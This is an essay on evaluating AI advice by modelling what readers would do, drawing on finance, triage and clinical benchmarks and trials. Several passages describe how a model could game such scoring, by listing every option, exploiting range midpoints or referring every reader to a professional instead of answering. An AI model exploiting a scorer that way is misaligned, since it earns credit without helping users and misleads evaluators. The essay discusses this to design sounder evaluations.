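The March version summarises these gaps as 4–5%. Each gap has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the gaps are probably real but could be much smaller or larger than the table shows.

To find the source of the gender gap, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock holdings came from what men and women had written, and a third from the added label. An evaluator who wrote one standard question for everybody would therefore miss most of the gap.

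### Whether the extractor produced the results

The rules for turning a reply into an action can create patterns that aren't in the advice. Suppose GPT-5.2 tells someone who has just lost their job to draw on their emergency fund as needed. The reply gives no amount, so under the rules the simulated person may withdraw nothing and live on unemployment benefit alone. Their spending would then fall by half, even though the advice was sensible.

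The researchers tested whether the extractor's rules affected the results by having GPT-5.2 give the amounts directly. Spending after a job loss came out nearly the same, so the rules are unlikely to explain that result. They may partly explain why the recommended saving rates seem to rely on rules of thumb. With the extractor, 31.0% of the rates were multiples of 10%, compared with 18.7% without it. Taking the midpoint of a range can produce round numbers, since 15–25% becomes 20%. But GPT-5.2 also had fuller information about each person in the direct test, which may also have contributed to the difference.

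Choukhmane and colleagues also checked how much the extractor's answers vary. The recommended annual spending had a typical standard deviation of $335 when the extractor processed the same reply five times, and $3,220 when GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply each time. The extractor is therefore fairly consistent, and most of the variation comes from the advice.

But an extractor can be consistently wrong. One that always counted "FUN" money as savings would show no variation. Neither test compares the extractor's amounts with how people interpret the same replies. An evaluator could do that by showing a few hundred replies to ordinary readers and comparing what they say they would do with what the extractor recorded.

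### Following advice is different from receiving it

The study assumes that a person follows new advice exactly, every year, for up to 68 years. Choukhmane and colleagues say they measure the effect of following advice, and leave to future work its effect on people who receive it, whether or not they follow it. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, quotes Choukhmane as saying that "we know very little" about whether people act on what AI models tell them about money. The study cites early evidence from Moss and colleagues, who found that users of an AI-powered investment adviser acted on its recommendations, and that those who intervened more tended to get worse returns for the risk they took.

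The best advice can depend on how closely people follow it. GPT-5.2 recommended so much saving that the life-cycle model could match it only under the assumption that people care more about future spending than present spending. Someone who followed that advice exactly would save too much, but the researchers point out that high targets could partly make up for people falling short of them. If someone should save 15% of their income but manages only two-thirds of any target, the best target to give them is 22.5%.

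### Ranges, menus and hedges

The financial rules always reduce a reply to one set of amounts. For many kinds of advice, it is more realistic to assign a probability to each action the person might take. The codings suggested here use the invented chest-pain numbers from earlier, where going to hospital is worth −1, waiting at home is worth −5, and people who get no advice average −2.2.

Taking the midpoint of a range works well when outcomes change smoothly, as they roughly do with small differences in saving, but it can hide serious harm when there is a threshold. Suppose a reply tells someone with an infection to see a doctor in one to seven days, and the infection becomes dangerous after five. The midpoint of four days looks safe, but if readers' visits are spread evenly over the week, two in seven go too late. A better default is to spread the probability evenly across the range, then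 adjust it once there is evidence about what readers choose. This also makes it harder for a model to exploit the midpoint. An amount described as "fine", like the $50–$200 a month, is better treated as a minimum that some readers will settle for.

A menu is a reply that lists several actions without choosing between them. The extractor should divide the probability among the options the reader could really take, equally if nothing better is known, and give more to any option the reply recommends. If it credited the reply with its best option instead, a model could score well by listing everything. "Go to hospital or wait and see" would then score −1, the same as a clear instruction to go, whereas an even split gives −3.

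When a reply offers several options, how much the choice matters can depend on the reader. GPT-5.2 offered the 22-year-old a stock market fund or a target-date fund. The July rules treat a target-date fund as 90% stocks at that age, so the choice hardly matters. At 65, they treat it as 40% stocks, so the two options are very different investments.

Hedged advice, such as "you may want to consider going to hospital", names the same action as a firm instruction, but fewer people are likely to follow it. The extractor should record the same action with a lower probability, though only observing real readers can show how much lower it should be.

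### Advice with conditions

Some conditions concern facts that the reader can check immediately. For example, GPT-5.2 told the 22-year-old to contribute enough to get the full employer match if they had a 401(k), a US workplace pension. The extractor should check the user's profile for a 401(k) or, if the profile lacks that information, use the share of similar people who have one. The study could do neither, because its simulated people have only ordinary taxable savings. The 401(k) advice may have been the most valuable sentence in the reply, but it had no effect on the result. The list of possible actions therefore limits the mapping as much as the rules do.

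Other conditions depend on what happens later, as in "wait at home, but go to hospital if it gets worse". The extractor should treat this as a plan, separate from waiting and going. The plan's value depends on how often symptoms get worse, how often people then go to hospital, and how much harm the delay does.

Suppose 60% of heart attacks get noticeably worse at home, and 80% of readers go to hospital when that happens. Going late leaves them with 40 units of harm in total instead of 100. The harm is therefore 40 in 48% of heart attacks and 100 in the rest, an average of 71.2. Heart attacks are 5% of cases, so they contribute −3.56 to the plan's value. If a tenth of the harmless pains also get worse and 80% of those readers go, the unnecessary visits add about −0.08, bringing the plan's value to about −3.6.

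This advice would score −5 if the extractor ignored the condition, and −1 if it picked up only the word "hospital". Clear conditions also score higher. Readers are more likely to act on "if the pain spreads to your arm or jaw" than on "if it gets worse", so the 80% should rise.

### Referrals, questions and refusals

"Talk to a doctor" and "see a financial adviser" are actions, but their value depends on what happens afterwards. The extractor should record whom the reader is told to see and how soon. The evaluator then estimates how many readers will go, what it will cost them, what the professional is likely to recommend and what the reader will do in the meantime. For someone having a heart attack tonight, being told to see a doctor this week is close to being told to wait. If the evaluator treated every referral as perfect professional advice, a model could get an excellent score by referring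 every reader to a professional instead of answering.

When a reply is a clarifying question, the fair approach is to continue the conversation until the user gets an answer or gives up, because the question isn't advice yet. Scoring the question on its own would penalise the kind of interviewing that made diagnoses more accurate in the Fitbit study by Breda and colleagues. But some users leave when they are asked a question. Suppose the advice that follows one question convinces 98% of those who stay to go to hospital. Users who stay then average −1.08, and those who leave average −2.2, the same as people with no advice. Asking the question beats the short reply's −1.4 as long as fewer than about 29% of users leave.

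If the evaluation allows only one reply, the evaluator should count questions separately and leave them out of the average. The financial study avoided the issue by collecting one-off requests instead of conversations.

After a refusal, the best starting assumption is that people do what they would have done without advice. In the chest-pain example, scoring against the do-nothing baseline would then give a refusal 2.8 units, more than the fuller reply's 1.6, by crediting it with hospital visits that would have happened anyway. The evaluator should therefore compare refusals with what people do without advice, which gives a score of zero. If the refusal includes an emergency number, the extractor should treat that part as a referral.

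The financial rules handle all three badly. Under these rules, when a reply contains no amount to spend or save, the simulated person spends their entire income for the year. After a refusal, the 22-year-old would spend all $29,480, although the person who wrote the question didn't "spend a lot besides normal expenses". The July version at least marks these cases, so an evaluator could find and recode them.

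### What the reply leaves out

No reply covers everything a person might do. The extractor should work from a list of actions written before anyone reads the reply, and label each one as recommended, advised against or not mentioned. An action that the reply doesn't mention keeps the same probability that the person would take it without any advice. In medicine, evaluators can match replies to lists of actions to which doctors have already assigned values.

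The financial rules follow this principle for existing investments, leaving them where they are unless the reply says to move them. This fits the study's finding that people's mix of stocks and bonds drifted almost exactly as the markets moved it, with hardly any rebalancing. The same drift occurred when GPT-5.2 gave the amounts directly, so the advice itself seems not to have addressed rebalancing. For saving, the rules do the opposite and assume the person saves nothing if the reply doesn't mention saving.

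What a reply leaves out can also change what people do. Someone who reads three paragraphs about acid reflux and nothing about the heart may conclude that their heart is fine, and become less likely to go to hospital than if they hadn't asked. An extractor that looks only for instructions can't detect this effect. To measure it, an evaluator has to show the reply to some people, show nothing to others, and compare how many in each group decide to go.

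## Putting a value on what follows

Once the extractor has recorded that a reader will go to hospital, sell shares or cut a price, the evaluator still has to say how good or bad that would be. This is V(a) in the formula, and there are four main ways to get it:

- Simulate the results, as Choukhmane and colleagues did with a lifetime of saving and spending. A simulation can cover decades, but its values are only as good as its assumptions.
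- Ask experts to rate the benefit or harm of each action.
- Use a task with a known right answer.
- Follow real people and record what happens to them.

Scoring is easy when the right answer is known. In the Oxford trial, it meant checking whether participants chose the level of care that the doctors had agreed on. In some shopping tasks, the evaluator knows in advance how much the simulated customer values each product.

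But marking answers right or wrong gives every mistake the same weight. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage means advising more. With the invented chest-pain numbers, staying at home when the risk of a heart attack is 5% is 4 units worse than going to hospital. Going to hospital when the risk is only 0.5% is half a unit worse than waiting. A right-or-wrong score counts each as one error, although the under-triage is eight times as bad.

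### Rating 4,249 actions one by one

Expert ratings can make these distinctions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) describes a benchmark that rates the harm from medical actions. The researchers started with 16,399 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Eight language models then suggested good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case. After the researchers merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained, such as ordering a urine test or starting a five-day course of a particular antibiotic.

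Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action on a nine-point scale. Low ratings are for actions that would harm the patient if taken, high ratings are for actions that would harm the patient if omitted, and the middle is for actions whose benefit is uncertain. At both ends, the rating also shows whether the harm would be mild, moderate or severe, using World Health Organization definitions. Failing to order a vital test can therefore count as much as prescribing a dangerous drug.

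For 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of each other. In the first version of the benchmark, an error counted as severe only if all three physicians called it severe. Otherwise it dropped to moderate, so one physician's severe rating could not decide the result.

The ratings treat actions as largely independent, with exceptions such as two antibiotics that would work equally well. Real treatments depend on one another more than this. A drug may be safe only if the doctor also orders a blood test, so its value depends on the rest of the plan.

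### How much worse is severe harm?

A reply usually recommends several actions, so the evaluator has to combine their ratings into one number. In the revised benchmark, Wu and colleagues use a severity-weighted F1 score, in which mild harm has a weight of 1, moderate harm 8 and severe harm 24. The score combines two measures:

- Recall is the share of the appropriate actions, by weight, that the reply includes.
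- Precision is the share of the reply's recommendations, by weight, that are appropriate.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reply has to do well on both to get a high score. Recommending the right drug with a different dose earns half credit, and actions of uncertain benefit count for a third.

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions. Leaving out one would do severe harm, leaving out another moderate harm, and leaving out either of the other two mild harm. Their weights add up to 34. The last column of the table shows a simpler calculation that isn't part of the benchmark. It adds the weights of the appropriate actions in the reply and subtracts those of the harmful ones.

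| Reply | Recall | Precision | F1 | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the vital action, plus a mildly harmful one | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.44 | +9 |
| Only the vital action | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | +24 |
| One minor action and a severely harmful one | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −23 |
| No action | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The weights work as intended in the top two rows, where one vital recommendation scores higher than three less important ones. But the reply in the third row gets a slightly higher F1 than no action, even though it would leave the patient far worse off. F1 can't go below zero, so although it can rank models, it can't show that a reply did more harm than good. A follower score needs a measure more like the one in the last column.

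The weights are also debatable. Wu and colleagues searched for the lowest weights at which small changes barely affected the ranking of models. This makes the ranking dependable but doesn't show that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. Under these weights, 25 mild rashes would be worse than one disabling stroke, and most patients would probably disagree. Decision curve analysis handles this better because the doctor states the ratio openly. An evaluator of advice could do the same and publish results for several ratios.

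### Most of the severe errors were omissions

Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases in the revised benchmark had the potential for severe harm, compared with 37% for a policy of doing nothing. These percentages are for cases difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist and are calculated as if someone followed the advice exactly, so they don't predict how many real patients would come to harm.

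Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, partly because of how the researchers built the lists of actions. In the first version, omissions were 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but also 63.9% of those made by a program that picked actions at random.

A model that recommends very little isn't necessarily safe. In the first version, prompting for more recommendations made GPT-5's advice safer, but it made advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, less safe.

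Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grading often counted an action as omitted when the reply only implied it. For example, a reply that advises a patient with chest pain to go to the emergency department might lose credit for not mentioning the heart tracing that staff there would do anyway. The true share of omissions is probably lower than reported, and the benchmark may favour models that spell everything out.

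A judge model graded each reply by checking it against the list of actions. It agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other, as measured by kappa. This agreement supports using the model in place of a human grader, but it doesn't rule out mistakes about implied actions, because people who grade by the same strict rules would make the same mistakes. It also doesn't test the harm ratings, which the judge model takes as given.

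### Doctors who left good suggestions unused

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 practising physicians, most of them in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six of the cases. They had no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. The researchers graded the plans the same way as the models' replies.

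AI assistance reduced the potential harm in the plans, but physicians still left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

So even trained readers don't follow advice literally. A score for GPT-5.4's text alone would have credited the model with actions that nobody included in a plan. It would also have left out appropriate actions that the physicians added and GPT-5.4 had missed.

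### Asking people how things turned out

Expert ratings are still predictions, and the obvious way to check them is to find out what happened to people who took the advice. In the trial of GPT-4o's personal advice mentioned at the start, Luettgau and colleagues contacted participants again two to three weeks after the conversation. Some had discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with the model, while a control group had talked to it about hobbies and interests.

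In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. That difference had disappeared by the follow-up, so the advice produced no lasting gain over a casual chat.

People who followed the advice on their problems had improved more by the follow-up than people who ignored it. But the difference was at least as large in the control group, where people received suggestions about their hobbies. Without that group, the first result would have looked like evidence that the advice worked. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow more advice and feel better, whatever the advice is about.

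The control group also helps evaluators avoid blaming the advice for harm it didn't cause. About 6–8% of participants in each group, including the control group that chatted about hobbies, developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or got noticeably worse. An evaluator who followed only the advice groups might have blamed GPT-4o.

The results depend on participants' reports of what they did, and some may have said they followed the advice because that seemed like the right answer to give. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial provides little evidence of how often unfiltered advice causes serious harm.

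### Business advice that helped some and hurt others

Profits are easier to measure than well-being. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, while the others received business guides. The researchers then surveyed the owners' revenues and profits over the next two months.

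On average, the assistant made no detectable difference, but stronger and weaker businesses had opposite results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well earned about 15% more with the assistant, though this estimate is uncertain. Those whose businesses had been doing poorly earned about 8% less. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10%.

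The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each on average. The difference seems to come from which suggestions they used. Struggling owners were more likely to cut prices or pay for advertising. Successful owners picked changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

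Cutting prices may be sensible for a shop with loyal customers and a healthy margin, but ruinous for one that barely breaks even. An expert who rated the suggestion without knowing the business could easily miss this difference. The value of an action, V(a), therefore has to depend on who takes it. When the advice offers many options, the probability of each action given the advice, P(a | t), has to depend on that too.

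### Better decisions without clearly better health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial that collected both expert ratings and patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by the healthcare company Penda Health. The clinicians were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without GPT-4o, which read their notes and suggested diagnoses and treatments.

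Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits clearly preferred the assisted officers' work. The odds that they rated a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate leaned in the model's favour, but the range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

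There are at least three possible explanations. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so a better plan may have made little difference to them. The officers also didn't always use the advice. The researchers examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the most serious warnings. Experts rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 20% fully and another 57% in part. The trial may also have been too small. It recorded 33 deaths and hospital admissions in total, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

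The trial therefore doesn't show whether the experts' ratings are a good guide to patients' health. Most evaluators will never have 100,000 patients, so they will have to use ratings or simulations and check them against real outcomes where they can.

### Judging the decision or the result

Follow-up data make it tempting to grade each piece of advice by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) showed how strong this temptation is by asking 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told the man survived and −0.05 when told he died, although the physician had known the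 same facts in both cases.

At face value, the operation was a good bet, even though the man died. A 92% chance of 15 more years is worth 13.8 years, compared with 10 years without surgery. When asked, students agreed that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but their ratings were affected anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 participants.

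Grading single outcomes would reward dangerous advice in the chest-pain example. Of every 100 people who wait at home, 95 end up one unit better off than someone who went to hospital. An evaluator who compared one person who waited with one who went would therefore prefer the advice to wait 95% of the time.

Averaging over many people solves this problem by evening out luck, but it takes a lot of them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the short reply and the fuller one, an evaluator who used only the harm people actually suffered would need roughly 660 readers per reply. If the evaluator instead records whether each reader goes to hospital, and values going at −1 and waiting at −5, they need fewer than 20 per reply.

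This is a strong practical reason to score expected values. But the saving depends on the −1 and −5 being right, and real outcomes are still the best way to check those values. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes. A run of similar cases can correct someone's beliefs about the odds, and a bad result can reveal that the decision-maker knew something the judge didn't.

### Averages and rare disasters

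Expected value treats a certain loss of 1 unit as equal to a 1% chance of losing 100. Many people would prefer the certain loss to the risk of disaster, especially if the disaster would be their own. An evaluator who shares this preference could score each reply by its worst possible outcome, but this often distinguishes poorly between replies. Some readers wait at home whichever chest-pain reply they get, so the worst outcome is −100 for both.

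Averaging the worst few per cent of outcomes works better. For the worst 5% of readers, the average is −10.9 after the short reply and −60.4 after the fuller one. This gap is much wider than the one between the ordinary averages, −1.4 and −3.4, because six times as many people stay at home with a heart attack after the fuller reply.

By contrast, the safety score in the first version of the benchmark by Wu and colleagues caps the harm in each case at the weight of one severe error, so a plan with three severe errors scores the same as a plan with one. The cap keeps a few terrible plans from dominating the average. That may be reasonable for comparing models, but it hides the plans a hospital would most want to know about.

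The revised benchmark also tests whether a model is consistently good. It presents each case in its original form and ten altered ones, and the researchers look at the worst score across them. A model with a good average can still give poor advice when a doctor phrases the question badly. Systems that look up medical sources held up better than general models.

### How long to keep counting

When Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being right after the conversation, advice looked slightly harmful. Two to three weeks later, it looked neutral. Career advice might take a year to help, and neither measurement would show that benefit.

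The same problem affects the other trials. A struggling shop that pays for advertising loses money right away but may win customers later, so measuring only two months of profits could make the advice look worse than it was. In the Kenyan clinics, 14 days was long enough to see whether an infection cleared up, but not whether treating someone's high blood pressure prevented a stroke.

A longer follow-up isn't always better, because it is slow and because more of what happens to people over time has nothing to do with the advice. One compromise is to measure something early that experts know leads to the outcome, such as blood pressure, and use existing research to estimate the outcome from it.

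For financial advice, the evaluator also has to decide how much the distant future counts. Economists usually discount future benefits by a fixed percentage per year. At 3%, a benefit 40 years away counts for 31% of its value, and at 5% it counts for 14%. Advice to save hard for retirement could therefore look good at the lower rate and poor at the higher one, even if evaluators agreed about what would happen.

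### Effects on other people

The physicians who rated actions for Wu and colleagues considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or pressure on the health system, although the "uncertain" category covers some wasteful tests. Because the scoring also penalizes omissions heavily, it favors models that recommend more tests and referrals.

*Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the ones physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests may have been worth the money, but we can't tell which from a score that counts only harm to the patient.

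Counting effects on other people can reverse a ranking. Suppose each hospital visit in the chest-pain example also reduces value for other people by 5 units in total, through staff time and longer queues. Going is now worth −6 and waiting is still worth −5. The short reply scores −5.9 and the fuller one −5.4, so the fuller reply, which keeps more people at home, now ranks higher. The risk above which going is worthwhile rises from 1% to 6%.

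Effects on others can also be good. When the struggling Kenyan shops cut their prices, their customers gained some of what the owners lost. In the clinics, spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

Someone who asks about chest pain probably expects advice that serves their own interests, while a public health service also has to consider the other patients waiting for care. The evaluator should report the score for the user separately from the effects on others, so that each audience can decide how to combine them.

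### What to compare the advice with

Every model in the revised benchmark did better than doing nothing. The worst model had a third fewer cases with potential for severe harm, and the best had 92% fewer. Doing nothing would be hard to beat for ordinary colds, but it was an unusually bad choice in these cases because a doctor had already seen a reason to consult a specialist.

The weakest models gave advice that was better than none but worse than a doctor's. For the first version of the benchmark, ten internal medicine physicians worked through 30 of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on safety, while the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower.

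The trials with real people also used different baselines, which affects what their results mean:

| Trial | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chat with the same model about hobbies | No lasting gain in well-being |
| Otis and colleagues | Business guides | No average gain in revenue or profit |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officers working without the model | Better-rated plans, no clear change in treatment failure |

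The well-being trial compared advice with a chat about hobbies, which may have its own benefits, so the trial can't show whether advice is better than no conversation. The business guides were close to a do-nothing baseline, since only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business. The clinical officers were a strong baseline because Penda Health already audited their work and gave them regular feedback.

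Even the do-nothing baseline changed between versions of the benchmark. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the revised one. An evaluator who compares a new model with a published baseline should therefore score both under the same rules.

It is best to compare the advice both with doing nothing and with what users would otherwise have done, because the two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose that, in cases like those in the benchmark, a model's advice could lead to severe harm 20% of the time, a local doctor's advice 12%, and doing nothing 37%. The model would then be a large improvement for someone who would otherwise do nothing, but worse for someone who would have seen the doctor.

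## When raters disagree about what the advice implied

Follower scores rest on human judgement, and people who judge the same reply independently often disagree. A single agreement figure doesn't show what they disagree about, which could be any of these:

- what the reply tells the reader to do
- what the reader should do
- how bad a mistake would be

Suppose two raters both mark a reply about chest pain as bad advice:

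| | What the reply says | What the patient should do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Wait | Go to hospital | Bad |
| Rater 2 | Go to hospital | Wait | Bad |

Raters can give a reply the same grade while disagreeing about what it implied. They can also read a reply the same way and grade it differently because they disagree about the medicine.

An evaluator should therefore ask raters about each point separately. Different readings of a reply change what followers do, so they belong in P(a | t). Disagreements about which action is right or how harmful a mistake would be belong in V(a).

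### What the reply tells the reader to do

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models judge the urgency of medical problems. Its 914 cases come from five public datasets and include forum posts, chatbot conversations and written clinical cases. The benchmark uses four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

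For every case, each model chose one of the four levels and also wrote a free reply, as it would to a user. A judge model, GPT-4.1, then classified each free reply by the level its main recommendation conveyed.

To check the judge model, two of the researchers independently labelled 132 of the free replies. They didn't know which model had written a reply, which level was correct or what the judge model had chosen. Excluding replies that either found unclear, they picked the same level 73.3% of the time. The judge model agreed with one researcher 74.8% of the time and with the other 83.8%.

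The judge model can therefore apply these rules about as consistently as a person. But the researchers used a written rubric that patients don't have, and Linzmayer and colleagues point out that their check doesn't test how patients would interpret the replies.

The percentages also leave out replies rated unclear, which may matter most because patients may act on them in different ways. One researcher found 1 reply unclear, while the other found 15. If these count as disagreements, the researchers agreed on 64.4% of replies. The judge model had to pick a level every time, so it could not flag a reply as unclear.

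Raters may find shorter advice easier to label. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on psychiatric cases, using prompts that requested one-sentence recommendations. Two people labelled 240 of the recommendations and agreed 82.6% of the time, although the cases and labels also differed from those in AcuityBench.

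Labels also depend on the raters' instructions. The judge model in AcuityBench looked for the main recommendation. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, told raters to record the strongest referral anywhere in the reply. Suppose a reply suggests calling a doctor tomorrow, then mentions near the end that the emergency department is also an option. Its main recommendation is to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, but its strongest referral is to the emergency department. The two studies would score this reply differently even if the raters within each study agreed perfectly.

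### Emergency advice that comes second

The models in AcuityBench conveyed less urgency in their free replies than when they chose a level. When the two differed, the free reply conveyed the lower level 91% of the time on average. The table shows three of the models on the 527 cases with a single correct level.

| | Under-triage, chosen level | Under-triage, free reply | Over-triage, chosen level | Over-triage, free reply |
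|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.4 was right 77.2% of the time either way, so its accuracy alone would have hidden the doubling in under-triage.

In emergencies, the free replies often opened with a softer suggestion, such as contacting a doctor or visiting an urgent care clinic, and only later listed the signs that should send someone to the emergency department. The judge model followed its instructions and usually recorded the softer suggestion. A patient might also take that suggestion as the advice, or might read on and recognise their symptoms in the list.

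The drop in urgency may therefore come partly from the labelling rule. An evaluator could test this by moving the emergency advice to the top of the reply without changing the wording, then asking readers of each version what they would do.

### What the reader should do

For 667 of the cases in AcuityBench, five emergency physicians per case independently chose the right level of care, from a panel of 20. They could also choose two neighbouring levels if both seemed reasonable. Linzmayer and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

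α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.863 for 450 of the cases and 0.041 for the other 217.

The researchers sorted the cases by how much the physicians disagreed before calculating these figures, so agreement was bound to be higher in one group than in the other. The figures therefore don't show that physicians agree almost completely about most cases and not at all about the rest. The alpha for all 667 cases together, 0.545, is a better guide to how well physicians agree on cases like these.

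The split still helps decide how to score each case. In 217 cases, about a third, a single correct answer would misrepresent what the physicians thought. But each case had only five raters, and a different five physicians would probably have moved some cases from one group to the other.

The sorting rule also matters. The distance between two ratings is the square of the number of levels between them, and a case counts as ambiguous if the average distance between pairs of raters is above 0.75. This has some surprising results:

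| Five physicians' ratings | Average distance | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Three say emergency department, two say 24–48 hours | 0.6 | Consensus |
| Four say emergency department, one says within weeks | 1.6 | Ambiguous |

A "consensus" emergency can therefore be one where two of the five physicians would let the patient wait a day.

Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted their 112 psychiatric cases differently. Between five and eight clinicians rated each case, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.502. If at least 75% chose the same level, only that level counted as correct. Otherwise, if all the clinicians, or all but one, chose from the same two neighbouring levels, either level counted. This rule covered all but two cases, and it avoids penalising a chatbot for a choice many clinicians would defend.

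The choice of reference can also change the main result. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies when the researchers defined emergencies by the level each case was written to illustrate, and 8.1% of the cases that at least 75% of clinicians rated as emergencies.

Physicians can disagree about what to do even when they agree on what makes a case difficult. Linzmayer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose a level for each ambiguous case and explain the source of the uncertainty. An emergency physician from outside the panel then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases. The physician chose the same level as GPT-5.4 in only 10 of them, but rated its explanation at least 4 out of 5 in all 20.

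One of these cases involved possible exposure to a bat. Both GPT-5.4 and the physician treated the answer as depending on whether the bat could have touched the person's skin, but GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department and the physician chose home.

When raters disagree because the case leaves out a fact, an evaluator can sometimes resolve the disagreement by adding that fact. But more facts won't help if physicians disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

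Language models are a poor substitute for a panel of experts in measuring disagreement. When the researchers pooled answers from three leading models, more than half of the answers matched in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians' ratings agreed that much in only 8.3%. An evaluator who asks several models, or one model several times, will probably underestimate how much experts disagree.

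### How bad a mistake would be

Raters can agree on what a reply says and what the patient needs but still disagree on how much a mistake matters. The physicians who rated harm for Wu and colleagues usually gave similar ratings to clearly good or bad actions, but their agreement doesn't settle how to weigh one kind of error against another.

Which model comes out ahead in AcuityBench can depend on how much worse a rater considers under-triage than over-triage. When the models chose a level, Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer errors overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini under-triaged fewer cases. Gemini is the better choice only if under-triage is more than about 2.3 times as bad as over-triage. Two raters who put the ratio at 2 and 10 would choose different models even if they agreed about every case.

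Weilnhammer and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to recommend overly urgent care more often. Evaluators can get a realistic set of ratios to report by asking raters how much worse they consider under-triage than over-triage.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The public dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, involves all of these disagreements. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2026 that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. They prompted it to choose one of four levels of care using only the information provided, even if it would normally ask questions first.

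The study's *Peer Review File* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the percentage covers only two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). It represents errors in 33 of 64 replies, and 28 of those errors were about asthma. The researchers had written two versions of each case, with and without test results, and varied details such as the patient's race and gender to get 16 replies to each version. One reviewer objected that these variations had little effect, so the test was less extensive than its 960 replies suggested.

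Reviewers asked for more detail about emergencies, so the researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies. Counting both sets of replies would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, although OpenAI may have updated the tool in the two and a half weeks between the tests. Neither figure estimates the rate for emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

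OpenAI objected to the format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower said the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The company said it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and was still improving it before a wider release (Medical Economics). It also said it continuously updates the model (Pulse).

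In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the format on other models. Their first experiment used their own cases. When the models had to pick a letter, three of the five rarely chose the emergency department for an asthma attack, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did in 25 attempts. When they could reply freely, all five recommended emergency care every time. An early version of the paper attributed the failures that Ramaswamy and colleagues had found to the forced choice.

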